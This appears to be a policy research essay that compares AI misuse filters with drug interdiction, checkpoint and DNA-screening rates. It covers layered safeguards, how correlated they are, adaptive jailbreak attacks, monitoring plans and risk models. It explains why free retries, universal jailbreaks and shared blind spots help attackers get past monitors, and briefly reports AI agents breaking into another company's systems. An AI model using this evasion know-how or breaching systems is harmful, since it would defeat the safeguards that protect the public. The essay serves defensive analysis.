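A refusal can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The refusal would still count as a successful block in the figures a developer might publish.

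Some bans probably did more good. Anthropic removed the account behind about 70 fake news sites before they had built a real audience. But it says influence operations often fail to attract one, so it's hard to know how much the ban changed.

### The people nobody caught

These reports cover only people who were caught. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common each kind is or what share of it developers find.

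The number of bans doesn't help much in estimating how much misuse a company misses. A company that bans 800 accounts may have found 80% of 1,000 misusers or 1% of 80,000. If bans double the next year, misuse may have grown or the company may have hired more investigators. Record drug seizures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Careless people are probably overrepresented because they are easier to catch. People who use only open-weight models on their own computers are missing. OpenAI learned that the Chinese operation ran models locally only because someone involved in it also used ChatGPT to tidy up the paperwork. A more careful operation would not have appeared in OpenAI's records at all.

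The near absence of Fable 5 from Anthropic's cases is similarly ambiguous. Its filters may have stopped or discouraged most misusers, but it had also been on sale for less than three months of the period, and skilled misusers may have gone unnoticed.

### Restrict access or prepare for its failure?

One response to these gaps is to set minimum standards for every developer and control more tightly who gets the most dangerous abilities. Further spending on the best filter achieves little while weaker ones remain, because blocked users can switch to those. Screening by a minority of DNA suppliers achieves little for the same reason. Raising the weakest services to a decent standard would stop more people. Anthropic also says that a classifier can't judge intent in advanced biology, and it wants to reserve the riskiest help for users it has vetted.

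Current rules don't go nearly that far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that a voluntary US framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models didn't cover open ones. Developers can still choose to wait, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at hacking. The delay lasted two weeks, which is short even compared with a lag of six months.

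The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks that trying to deny access to dangerous AI indefinitely will fail. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She argues that the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper to match. A novice who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for that, not the best one available.

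Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the computing power needed shrank to what a laptop can provide.

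She would instead treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples of preparation include helping power and water companies improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders. Filters are then useful for as long as the buffer lasts, and what defenders do in that time matters more than the catch rate.

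Supporters of tighter access can reply that the buffer is too short. Papadatos, of the campaign group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang changes tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even well-resourced defenders can be too slow. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Toner accepts much of this, saying that preparation might not be enough if AI advances very quickly and that she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive at once.

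Supporters of open models answer that the models also help people defend against attacks. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

A more basic problem is that minimum standards work only if they cover everyone who can build a capable open model, because a single release ends the delay for all. The leading open-weight models in these tests came from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so American rules alone would do little to lengthen the delay. Still, an agreement among a handful of developers is easier to imagine than one among 200 DNA suppliers, and it doesn't require monitoring everyone's computers.

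Toner herself favours limited measures to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much freedom to give up for a longer delay. The answer may differ between threats. The case for giving up some freedom to gain extra months is stronger in biology than in software, because six months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine for a new pathogen and get it to most of the world.

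## Do several layers of screening multiply protection?

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss only 1%, if either can block a request and their failures are independent. A third such filter would cut that to 0.1%. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and nuclear plants rely on it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs it too, because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

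### Filters that miss the same requests

The hopeful sum fails when both filters tend to miss the same requests. If each misses a share *m* of harmful requests, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, 3.7% of harmful requests get through, almost four times the 1% that would get through if the filters' misses were independent. When *r* is 1, the filters miss exactly the same requests and the second filter adds nothing.

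False positives add up as well. If two filters each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 2%. Five independent filters that each flag 1% would together flag 4.9%. Correlation helps here, because filters that make the same mistakes flag fewer harmless requests in total.

All this assumes that either filter can block a request alone. In the two-stage classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, both stages have to flag a request before the system blocks it, so anything that either stage misses gets through. An airport checkpoint, where several steps all have to work, has the same weakness. For two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, the results are very different:

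| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | Harmless requests blocked if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Both must flag | 19% | 16.3% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between misses for filters that check AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. The test included 560 actions that a safe system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a list of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

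Yang also calculates how many independent layers would give the same result as each combination. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, all four AI judges together were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers, while the rules plus a single judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. Using judges from different companies helped little. A layer's own accuracy also didn't show how much it would add to the others. Extra rules reduced the rule list's misses by a fifth, but the AI judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

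The rules still missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, so they are of limited use as a layer even if they fail independently of the others. No adversary adapted to the filters in this test either, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

AI filters probably share blind spots because the models behind them are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families lowers the correlation between their mistakes but doesn't remove their shared blind spots.

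Upgrading every filter may therefore help less than it seems. If better models cut the miss rate of each of two filters from 10% to 5% but raise the correlation between their misses from 0.3 to 0.6, the rate at which both miss falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

### What an adversary does to the correlation

Even filters that fail independently on ordinary harmful requests will fail together against someone who searches for requests that pass both. If each filter misses 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and 10 of those get past both, a request chosen at random has a 1% chance of success. But someone who keeps trying until a request works can then reuse it, and both filters will miss it every time.

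If half of all harmful requests come from people who have already found a way past both filters, each filter misses 55% of them overall. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 30% as the share that gets past both, but the true share is 50.5%. The correlation between the filters' misses has risen from zero to about 0.8, although the filters haven't changed.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated attacks on seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, with an attacker that knew which defence it faced. When they attacked each safeguard separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past all of a group of six. When they attacked those six as a single system, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five cut the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 points expected from the separate tests. They also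 tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

Most of these six safeguards did almost nothing alone, so the result is better evidence about stacking weak layers than about combining strong ones. The seventh, a separate AI model that judges requests and answers, did nearly all the blocking. It let through 3% alone, and the full stack let through 2%. But against a second kind of automated attacker it let through 19%, even though that attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

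The full stack also refused 83% of the harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Counting the prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone had predicted 60%. Of the 100 prompts, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some layers changed what the others judged. Testing the layers separately had made the stack look safer than it was and less likely to refuse harmless prompts.

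Correlated failures don't prove that two safeguards share a flaw, because some requests may be easier to get answered whatever safeguard is used. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71% of the association between the weaker safeguards' failures disappeared once they controlled for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request.

### Ten attempts at a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tested how well layered screening works when the attacker can retry. An AI attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests against two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

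They compared four configurations. The first had no added defence. The second used a "self-reminder", a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. The third used "spotlighting", which marked the user's text as data, not instructions to obey. The fourth, layered version combined both defences and had the model reread its answer in a fresh context, replacing the answer with a refusal if it looked harmful.

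| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | False refusals, Qwen | False refusals, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 60.3% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 56.7% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 45.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

Layering gave the lowest attack success rate on both models, though on Llama its lead over the self-reminder could be due to chance. It also roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen and tripled them on Llama. These refusals were measured on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer.

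On a fixed set of prompts, with one try each, the layered defence let through 9.7% on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama. At those rates, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 64% of the time on Qwen and 34% on Llama. The attacker succeeded less often than that on both models, which suggests that some requests got through easily while others were repeatedly blocked.

The successes overlapped, too. Of the requests that beat spotlighting on Qwen, 73% also beat the self-reminder, but the self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so the correlation is only about 0.3. This measures which requests were vulnerable to both defences. The attacker may have needed a different wording for each, and a single wording that passes both is harder to find.

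An earlier version of the defence had a much more concentrated weakness. To spare harmless users, it applied its protections only to requests that a classifier considered risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. The later layers never ran on these requests, so they couldn't correct the classifier's mistakes. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and accepted more false refusals.

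Most of the final version's advantage came from rereading the answer, whereas the other two layers work on the input. In the one-try test on Qwen, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks, and adding the second input defence lowered that to 18.3%. Adding the reread lowered it to 9.7%. The reread also caused fewer false refusals than the two input defences combined, accounting for 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama.

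Bayoumi and colleagues also repeated the attack on 100 requests while hiding Qwen's replies from the attacker. The attacker beat the layered defence on 41 of them, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance. The attacker benefited mainly from being able to retry without penalty.

### Layers that don't depend on the wording

Retrying becomes riskier for attackers when the developer can recognise them and act. Account history helps the developer recognise them. Bans and police referrals raise the chance that a caught attempt ends the attacker's campaign, although they detect nothing themselves. In the retry formula, that chance matters about as much as the miss rate.

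Identity checks make bans harder to escape and provide information that no classifier can get from a request. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that current filters infer a user's purpose from text the user wrote, which an adversary can make up. Under his proposal, most uses would need no verification, but advanced biology, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. He acknowledges that this raises problems of privacy and unequal access, and that mistaken flags would still frustrate users.

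Delayed human review gives the attacker no immediate clue about what went wrong. Reviewers can also search stored conversations for jailbreaks discovered since. But the attacker already has the answers by then, so the delay is tolerable only if the harmful project takes longer than the review.

These layers are less independent than they look, because a classifier's flag usually triggers them. If the classifier misses a request, no reviewer sees it and no ban follows, much as the 116 requests bypassed the rest of the early defence. Reviewing some accounts at random would reduce this dependence, but when misuse is rare, reviewers would seldom find any.

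Referring an action to a human also protects nobody until someone acts on the referral. One of Yang's AI judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, if those referrals count as catches, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses.

### Can weak filters be enough?

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a developer can prevent catastrophic misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. The plan does not require models more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were current when the group wrote the essay.

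For biological weapons, the developer would remove the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who had shown something like a passport. This model might cost five times as much, to pay for the safeguards and discourage unnecessary use. A varied set of AI monitors would score every exchange, and some would receive only the question, only the answer, or a paraphrase. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges and perhaps a few from every user. The developer would permanently ban anyone the experts caught seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI.

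The plan assumes that a would-be attacker needs a lot of help. Redwood Research imagines an attacker who needs 100 answers, facing monitors that have only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query and send 0.1% of harmless ones to a human. The chance of catching that person at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the monitors can stop nearly all such attackers if one catch is enough.

Both conditions matter:

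| Answers the attacker needs | Chance of stopping them if every catch ends the campaign | If one catch in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |

A separate biology service also makes human review more practical. If one attacker sends 100 queries among 100,000 harmless ones, experts have to read about 105 flagged exchanges, about five of them from the attacker. If the attacker's queries were mixed with 10 million ordinary chats instead, experts would have to read through 10,000 false alarms to find the same five.

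The calculation assumes each query has an independent chance of being caught, but an attacker who has found something the monitors miss may get all 100 queries past them. If the monitors miss every query from half of attackers and catch each query from the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but the chance of stopping an attacker drops from 99.4% to 50%. Redwood Research tries to prevent this by varying the monitors, and would test the system by asking skilled red teams to get about 50 different queries through undetected. The developer needs that test to tell the two cases apart, because both have the same 5% average.

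Redwood Research itself raises several objections, including that if more than 200 people try, one will probably succeed even if each has a 99.4% chance of being stopped. It answers that a developer with more than three open FBI investigations should close the service or spend much more on review. That would limit a growing problem, but the FBI may open an investigation too late to stop the first attack.

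A harder objection is that a few very good answers might be enough. Redwood Research doubts that between one and 30 queries would help much with a biological weapon, but says this might be a crux. That doubt was more plausible for GPT-4 than for a model that can do much of an expert's work from a single request. Customers who can fine-tune a model might also give it knowledge the monitors lack, and the plan does nothing about open-weight models.

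For cybercrime, Redwood Research suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000, since criminals can already hire hackers and AI mainly makes the work cheaper. That limit would allow screening to miss many more queries than it can in biology. But developers can't easily move programming help to a separate service, and they may be unable to check every programmer's identity. Without identity checks, banning a user may accomplish little.

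### From hours of evasion to an estimate of risk

Redwood Research's calculation assumes a catch rate and a number of queries. In a 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to replace some of these assumptions with measurements. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

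Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what the novice would need to ask. The red team's hours, plus the time added for bans, then give a curve of how long it takes to get any given number of those requests answered. Because the red team faces all the safeguards except bans at once, the developer doesn't have to guess how their failures correlate.

The next step converts those hours into a delay. If a novice could make some number of requests to an unguarded model in 60 days, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 40, the model assumes that the novice is as far along after 100 days as they would otherwise have been after 60. The expected harm per year is then

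*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The safeguards change only *p*(*t*).

In a simplified example, 100 people a year make an attempt, and those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. The work takes 60 days with an unguarded model, 100 with a guarded one and 150 with no AI. If 30 people would persist for 60 days, 12 for 100 and five for 150, the expected number of successful attacks is 3 a year with the unguarded model, 1.2 with the guarded one and 0.5 without AI. The safeguards prevent 1.8 successful attacks a year, but the guarded model still adds 0.7 a year compared with no AI.

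Now let 25 people persist for 100 days instead of 12. The red team's results are the same, but the safeguards prevent only 0.5 attacks a year and the guarded model adds 2.0. Experts also have to guess several of the other inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the filters | Red-team measurement, extrapolated |
| Time that bans add | Measurement, adjusted by experts for illegal methods that testers can't use |
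| How much an unguarded model helps | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model |
| Attempts per year | Expert guess |
| How long people persist | Expert guess |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert guess |
| Damage from a success | Expert guess |

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make them all conservative. For instance, the red team should be more skilled than the novices and free to pick the easiest requests. But a developer who is cautious at every step may end up restricting an AI model that poses little danger.

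The model also assumes that attempts are independent and fixed in number, so it leaves out people whom the safeguards deter from trying and people who try because of a new AI model. Attempts are not independent if many of them use the same jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak and find, with their example numbers, that risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level. The developer has time to respond because it has promised to fix such problems within one month. They warn that the argument is hard to make for harm that someone could cause with a few requests or within days, which is also where Redwood Research's plan is weakest.

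Even with guessed inputs, the method is useful for seeing which guesses matter and noticing when safeguards get worse. It is much less reliable for showing that the risk is below a particular number.

### Why so little legal morphine goes missing

Governments control legally made narcotics mostly by tracking who has them. Under treaties from 1961, 1971 and 1988, they license the firms that make and trade the drugs, and report expected needs and actual trade to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance. Mishra reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that the INCB describes diversion of these drugs into illegal markets as "very low". In a press release, the United Nations credits the system of estimates and assessments for this.

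A related system covers precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. An exporting country can notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, which gives officials time to check the buyer. More than 190 countries and territories took part in 2025, and the system monitored over 34,000 planned shipments. That March, it stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor.

Several features make this easier than screening AI requests. Physical goods leave a gap in the accounts when they go missing, whereas someone can copy an AI model's answer without a trace. Buyers of industrial chemicals can wait for approval, but chatbot users expect a reply within seconds. The 34,000 shipments a year come to about 93 a day worldwide, few enough for officials to investigate the suspicious ones. Nearly every country also takes part, so a trafficker can't easily find a legal supplier outside the system.

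"Very low" still needs some caution, because it is the judgment of the body that oversees the system, and officials may not notice all diversion. It presumably refers to wholesale trade, since large amounts of prescribed painkillers reached illegal users in the United States during its opioid epidemic. Low diversion also doesn't mean low drug use, because traffickers can make their own drugs. INCB (2026) warns that synthetic drugs and chemicals with many legal uses are putting the system under considerable strain.

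The controls may also keep medicine from people who need it. The INCB reports that morphine use remains concentrated in rich countries even though there is enough raw material. One possible reason is that some governments report estimates of their medical needs that are too low. Patients in those countries go without pain relief, which is a much worse false positive than a refused chatbot question.

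The closest AI equivalent would be a register of laboratories that need help with the riskiest biology. A laboratory could describe its project in advance, and the developer could compare later requests with that description. This could work for a few thousand institutions that already answer to safety committees and funders. It would be harder in cybersecurity, where many legitimate users are freelancers or volunteers and no authority keeps a list of them.

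## Do smuggling and checkpoint figures carry over to AI filters?

The US Coast Guard stops about 4% of the cocaine it knows about at sea, while Claude Fable 5 resisted 95% of adaptive attacks in a large test. This gap is weak evidence that AI filters work better, because one figure is a share of known cocaine and the other a share of attacks, and the smugglers had little in common with the test's attackers.

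| Field | Result | Denominator | Adversary | Sense of "stopping misuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Coast Guard removed 4.0% in fiscal year 2024 | Cocaine known to cross the transit zone on noncommercial vessels | Professional smugglers | Attempts blocked, by weight |
| Drugs | US customs seized 2.2% in fiscal year 2022 | Estimated cocaine available to enter the country | Professional smugglers | Attempts blocked, by weight |
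| Checkpoints | Officers found 3 of 70 items (4%) in 2015 | Covert tests at eight airports | Auditors posing as passengers | Attempts blocked |
| DNA orders | 2 of 38 suppliers (5%) didn't ship in 2023 | Suppliers that received a test order | Researchers with links to MIT | Attempts blocked |
| DNA orders | Patched software detected 97% on average | Redesigned proteins judged most likely to work | Design software that didn't respond to the patch | Attempts blocked |
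| AI filters | Fable 5 resisted 95.0% of adaptive searches | 7,826 harmful requests | An AI attacker limited to a few steps | Attempts blocked |
| AI filters | A universal jailbreak took over 7 hours | One model, biological misuse | A government expert | Time and money needed |

Nearly all of these results measure the share of attempts blocked, and the last measures time. None measures the share of people stopped or the harm prevented.

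Even within one field, the choice of denominator can greatly change the interception rate. UN figures reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV put cocaine production in 2023 at 3,708 tonnes and seizures at 2,275 tonnes. Dividing seizures by production gives 61%, about 15 times the Coast Guard's 4% for the same drug. Impurities and double counting inflate the 61%, but even half of it would be far above the Coast Guard's rate, because it counts seizures by every country at every stage of the trade.

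The checkpoint result is well supported for a leaked figure. Government officials confirmed the count to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, and Roth (2015) testified that the audit met the government's auditing standards. This support makes the result good evidence of what happened in those 70 tests, but not of how well another kind of screening would work.

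### What makes an AI filter's job easier

A filter inspects every request, whereas the Coast Guard often has no ship to send. Testimony in 2014 by the commander of US forces implies that they could pursue only 26% of suspected maritime trafficking. If so, the 11.2% of the known cocaine flow that the Coast Guard removed the next year was about 43% of what was within reach. That 43% is a fairer comparison for a filter than 11%, though it is very rough because the two figures cover different years and different forces.

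The Coast Guard also has difficulty getting more ships, whereas an AI developer can screen more traffic by buying a little more computing power. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026) reports that the first of the Coast Guard's new patrol cutters was running four years late, and that the service expects to be short of cutters until 2039.

A developer can also fix a filter for all its users at once. Microsoft says in *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that its team needed ten months to develop a patch for DNA-screening software and distribute it worldwide. Each supplier then had to install it. Anthropic had a new classifier running for all Fable 5 users 19 days after the government restricted the model, though it had withdrawn the model in the meantime. Developers of open-weight models can't patch a weakness, the UK AI Security Institute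 points out, because they no longer host the model.

Logs also let AI developers search past conversations, which customs officers can't do with a suitcase that has left the airport. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can check last month's conversations for it. It could also audit a random sample of old conversations, as US customs did with travellers under COMPEX, but without making anyone wait.

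Such an audit would still have to be enormous. If one request in a million is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, it misses an average of one harmful request in every 20 million requests. Finding ten misses would mean reviewing 200 million requests. Only another AI model could review that many, and it might miss the same harmful requests as the filter.

Finally, many would-be misusers are unskilled, unlike professional cocaine smugglers, and unskilled people most need a model's help. In the institute's tests, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as people with only the internet. Blocking a novice therefore removes more of their ability than blocking an expert would.

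But novices may not need much skill to get past a filter if software can do it for them, like the AI attacker in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

### What makes it harder

A smuggler who is caught loses the drugs and probably the boat, and may spend years in prison. Someone who attacks a checkpoint has to be there in person. A blocked request to an AI model costs a few dollars at most, and the sender may be in a country whose police have no interest in the case. The chance that a catch ends the campaign, as used in the retry formula, is therefore much lower for AI misuse, unless the developer does more than refuse.

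Attempts to beat an AI filter are also quick. Beating a filter that blocks 95% of attempts takes 20 tries on average, or 20 minutes at one try a minute. A smuggler who waits two weeks to learn what happened to each shipment would need 40 weeks for 20 tries, and the authorities could change their methods several times before then.

A smuggler who invents a good hiding place still needs a new load, vehicle and driver for each trip, which limits how much the method can move. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for thousands of people to use the same day. But the developer can read the same post and fix the weakness, so a careful group would keep the jailbreak to itself. The jailbreak would then last longer, but fewer people could use it.

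The last difference is that authorities can't seize information. Cocaine that gets past a patrol boat must still pass customs officers and inland police, any of whom may find it. A user can keep an AI model's answer on a laptop indefinitely and copy it for free. Investigators may be able to identify the recipient from the developer's logs. Someone building a weapon must also obtain materials and do physical work, so other safeguards, such as DNA screening, may still stop the project. But for a fraudulent email or malware, the answer may be nearly all the criminal needed.

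### The same catch rate at different stakes

Drug traffickers expect to lose some shipments and can stay in business anyway. Cocaine seizures reached a record in 2023, but the number of users had grown from 17 million to 25 million in a decade, according to NDTV. IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, argues against enforcement in *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), its critique of the latest UN drug report. The critique cites the UN's own estimate that 331 million people used an illegal drug in 2024, up 34% in ten years.

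If authorities stopped 95% of all cocaine, they would probably transform the market. The same rate would be much less reassuring against attacks that could each kill thousands of people. If ten groups independently tried to mount such an attack and screening had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40%.

On the other hand, a modest catch rate may prevent more harm with bioweapons than with drugs. Traffickers replace lost loads, so seizing half of them doesn't halve drug use. Nobody routinely replaces a would-be mass murderer who fails. If a safeguard stopped half of these people and they couldn't try again, expected deaths would fall by roughly half, even if people still didn't feel safe. Drug seizures achieve little partly because millions of paying customers sustain the market, and bioweapons have no such market.

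Most AI misuse falls between these extremes. Fraudsters, like traffickers, make many attempts and need only some to work, and each success does limited damage.

### An estimate for three kinds of adversary

To see how much the catch rate matters compared with everything else, suppose 100 people or groups each want one harmful answer. Some are careless. They ask plainly and often give up when refused. Others are persistent amateurs who reword the request and try again. A well-resourced group has experts, spare accounts and its own computers.

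| Input | Careless person | Persistent amateur | Well-resourced group | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number out of 100 | 90 | 9 | 1 | Assumed |
| Catch rate per attempt | 99% | 95% | 90% | 95% measured on a stand-in, the others assumed |
| Chance that a catch ends the campaign | 50% | 10% | 1% | Assumed |
| Chance of getting the same help elsewhere after being stopped | 20% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
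| Harm done by each one who gets help | 1 unit | 10 units | 1,000 units | Assumed |

The only measured input is the result for Fable 5. Franco measured it for short automated searches, each of which could include several rewrites, but here it stands in for one try by a person.

The retry formula gives a 2% chance that a careless person eventually gets past this filter, 34% for an amateur and 92% for the group. When help from other sources is included, 78% of careless people end up with nothing, compared with 33% of amateurs and less than 1% of such groups.

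The filter blocks 98% of all attempts. It stops 94% of the people from getting the answer from this model, but only 74% fail to get it anywhere. If everyone would otherwise have got help and done the harm listed, the filter prevents just 9% of it. A company could therefore truthfully publish the 98% figure even though the filter does almost nothing about the worst danger.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

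| Change | People who get no help anywhere | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 9% |
| Halve every miss rate | 75% | 10% |
| Double the chance that a catch ends the campaign | 75% | 10% |
| Halve the chance of getting help elsewhere | 84% | 14% |
| No help available elsewhere | 94% | 19% |
| Two well-resourced groups and 89 careless people | 73% | 5% |
| The group does 100 units of harm | 74% | 36% |

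Halving the miss rates would be technically difficult, and here it barely changes the number of people stopped or the harm prevented. Access to alternatives matters more, especially for the number of people stopped. The harm prevented depends most on how many capable groups there are and how much damage they could do, and nobody has measured either.

Some of this follows directly from the assumptions. The group accounts for 85% of the potential harm and nearly always succeeds, so the filter can't prevent much harm overall. For misuse where careless people do most of the damage, the last column would look more like the middle one.

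Changing one input at a time also understates what several changes could do together. Suppose the developer halved the miss rate against the group and raised the chance that a catch ends its campaign from 1% to 10%, while the chance of finding help elsewhere fell from 90% to 45%. Together, these changes would raise the chance that the group ends up with nothing from less than 1% to 36%, whereas any one of them alone would leave it at 6% or less.

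Officers caught only 4% of attempts in the 2015 checkpoint tests. If the filter in this example caught 4% of the group's attempts instead of 90%, the share of harm prevented would fall from 9.2% to 8.5%. The drop is small because a group that can retry almost freely and go elsewhere will usually get help at either catch rate.

### Choosing what to compare with

Using old interdiction rates to predict how well AI filters will work is reference-class forecasting. The theory comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and underestimate its cost, length and risks. A forecaster can correct for this by starting with how similar projects turned out. If most bridges of a certain type ran 40% over budget, the builder of the next one should allow for a similar overrun, even if the plans look good.

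But any project belongs to many classes, and their records can differ. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem and usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who hold that a probability is the frequency of something in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief.

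The online forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* describes a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz and was born in Germany. Each fact puts him in a different class, which may support a different prediction about him. According to the post, you can almost always pick a class that gives the result you want.

In fiscal year 2023, the Coast Guard stopped 3.7% of the known cocaine flow through the transit zone. According to GAO, it also stopped about 37% of the migrants known to be heading for the United States by sea. It had moved ships from drug patrols to migrant patrols, which must explain part of this tenfold difference. But many of the migrants were also in overloaded or unseaworthy boats, while traffickers use speedboats and submersibles.

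The choice of comparison can make AI filters look effective or ineffective. The migrant figures are encouraging, and those for legal narcotics are more so, since the body that oversees the controls describes diversion as very low. The cocaine figures are discouraging, as are those for the spam filter, whose catch rate fell from 80% to zero once the simulated spammer adapted. Results vary this much even for a single AI model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that one round of persuasive rewording worked on 7.6% of all harmful requests to Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

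One partial remedy is to choose the reference class by features that affect the outcome, before looking at its catch rate. These include the share of attempts inspected, how much an adversary loses when an attempt fails, and how easily they can switch suppliers. By those standards, DNA screening is probably the closest match to AI filters. Customers order remotely, the same product has legitimate and harmful uses, a refusal carries little penalty, and many suppliers compete. But it has the least public data, since the only large covert test with published results covered 38 suppliers on one occasion.

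### Whether to keep the comparison

The best argument for dropping the comparison is that AI filters can now be tested directly. Testers have recorded hundreds of thousands of attempts on the models themselves, and they can repeat the tests whenever a developer changes a filter. With that much direct evidence, a forecaster should give little weight to a loosely similar case. The drug figures also largely reflect a shortage of ships, which has no parallel in AI, and the best-known checkpoint figure is 11 years old. Quoting these figures could also mislead people, because a number like 4% is easy to remember and may make them expect filters to fail that badly without giving them any reason to.

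The reason to keep using the drug-smuggling data is that direct tests of AI filters don't show how attackers adapt over time. The tests mostly last days or weeks, and end when the attacker either gets a harmful answer or runs out of tries. Nobody tracks whether the people who fail give up, come back next month or use another model. The drug data are crude, but they cover decades, including what traffickers did after enforcement improved. They show that authorities can keep stopping a roughly constant share of a trade while it quadruples, which no test of an AI filter could have shown.

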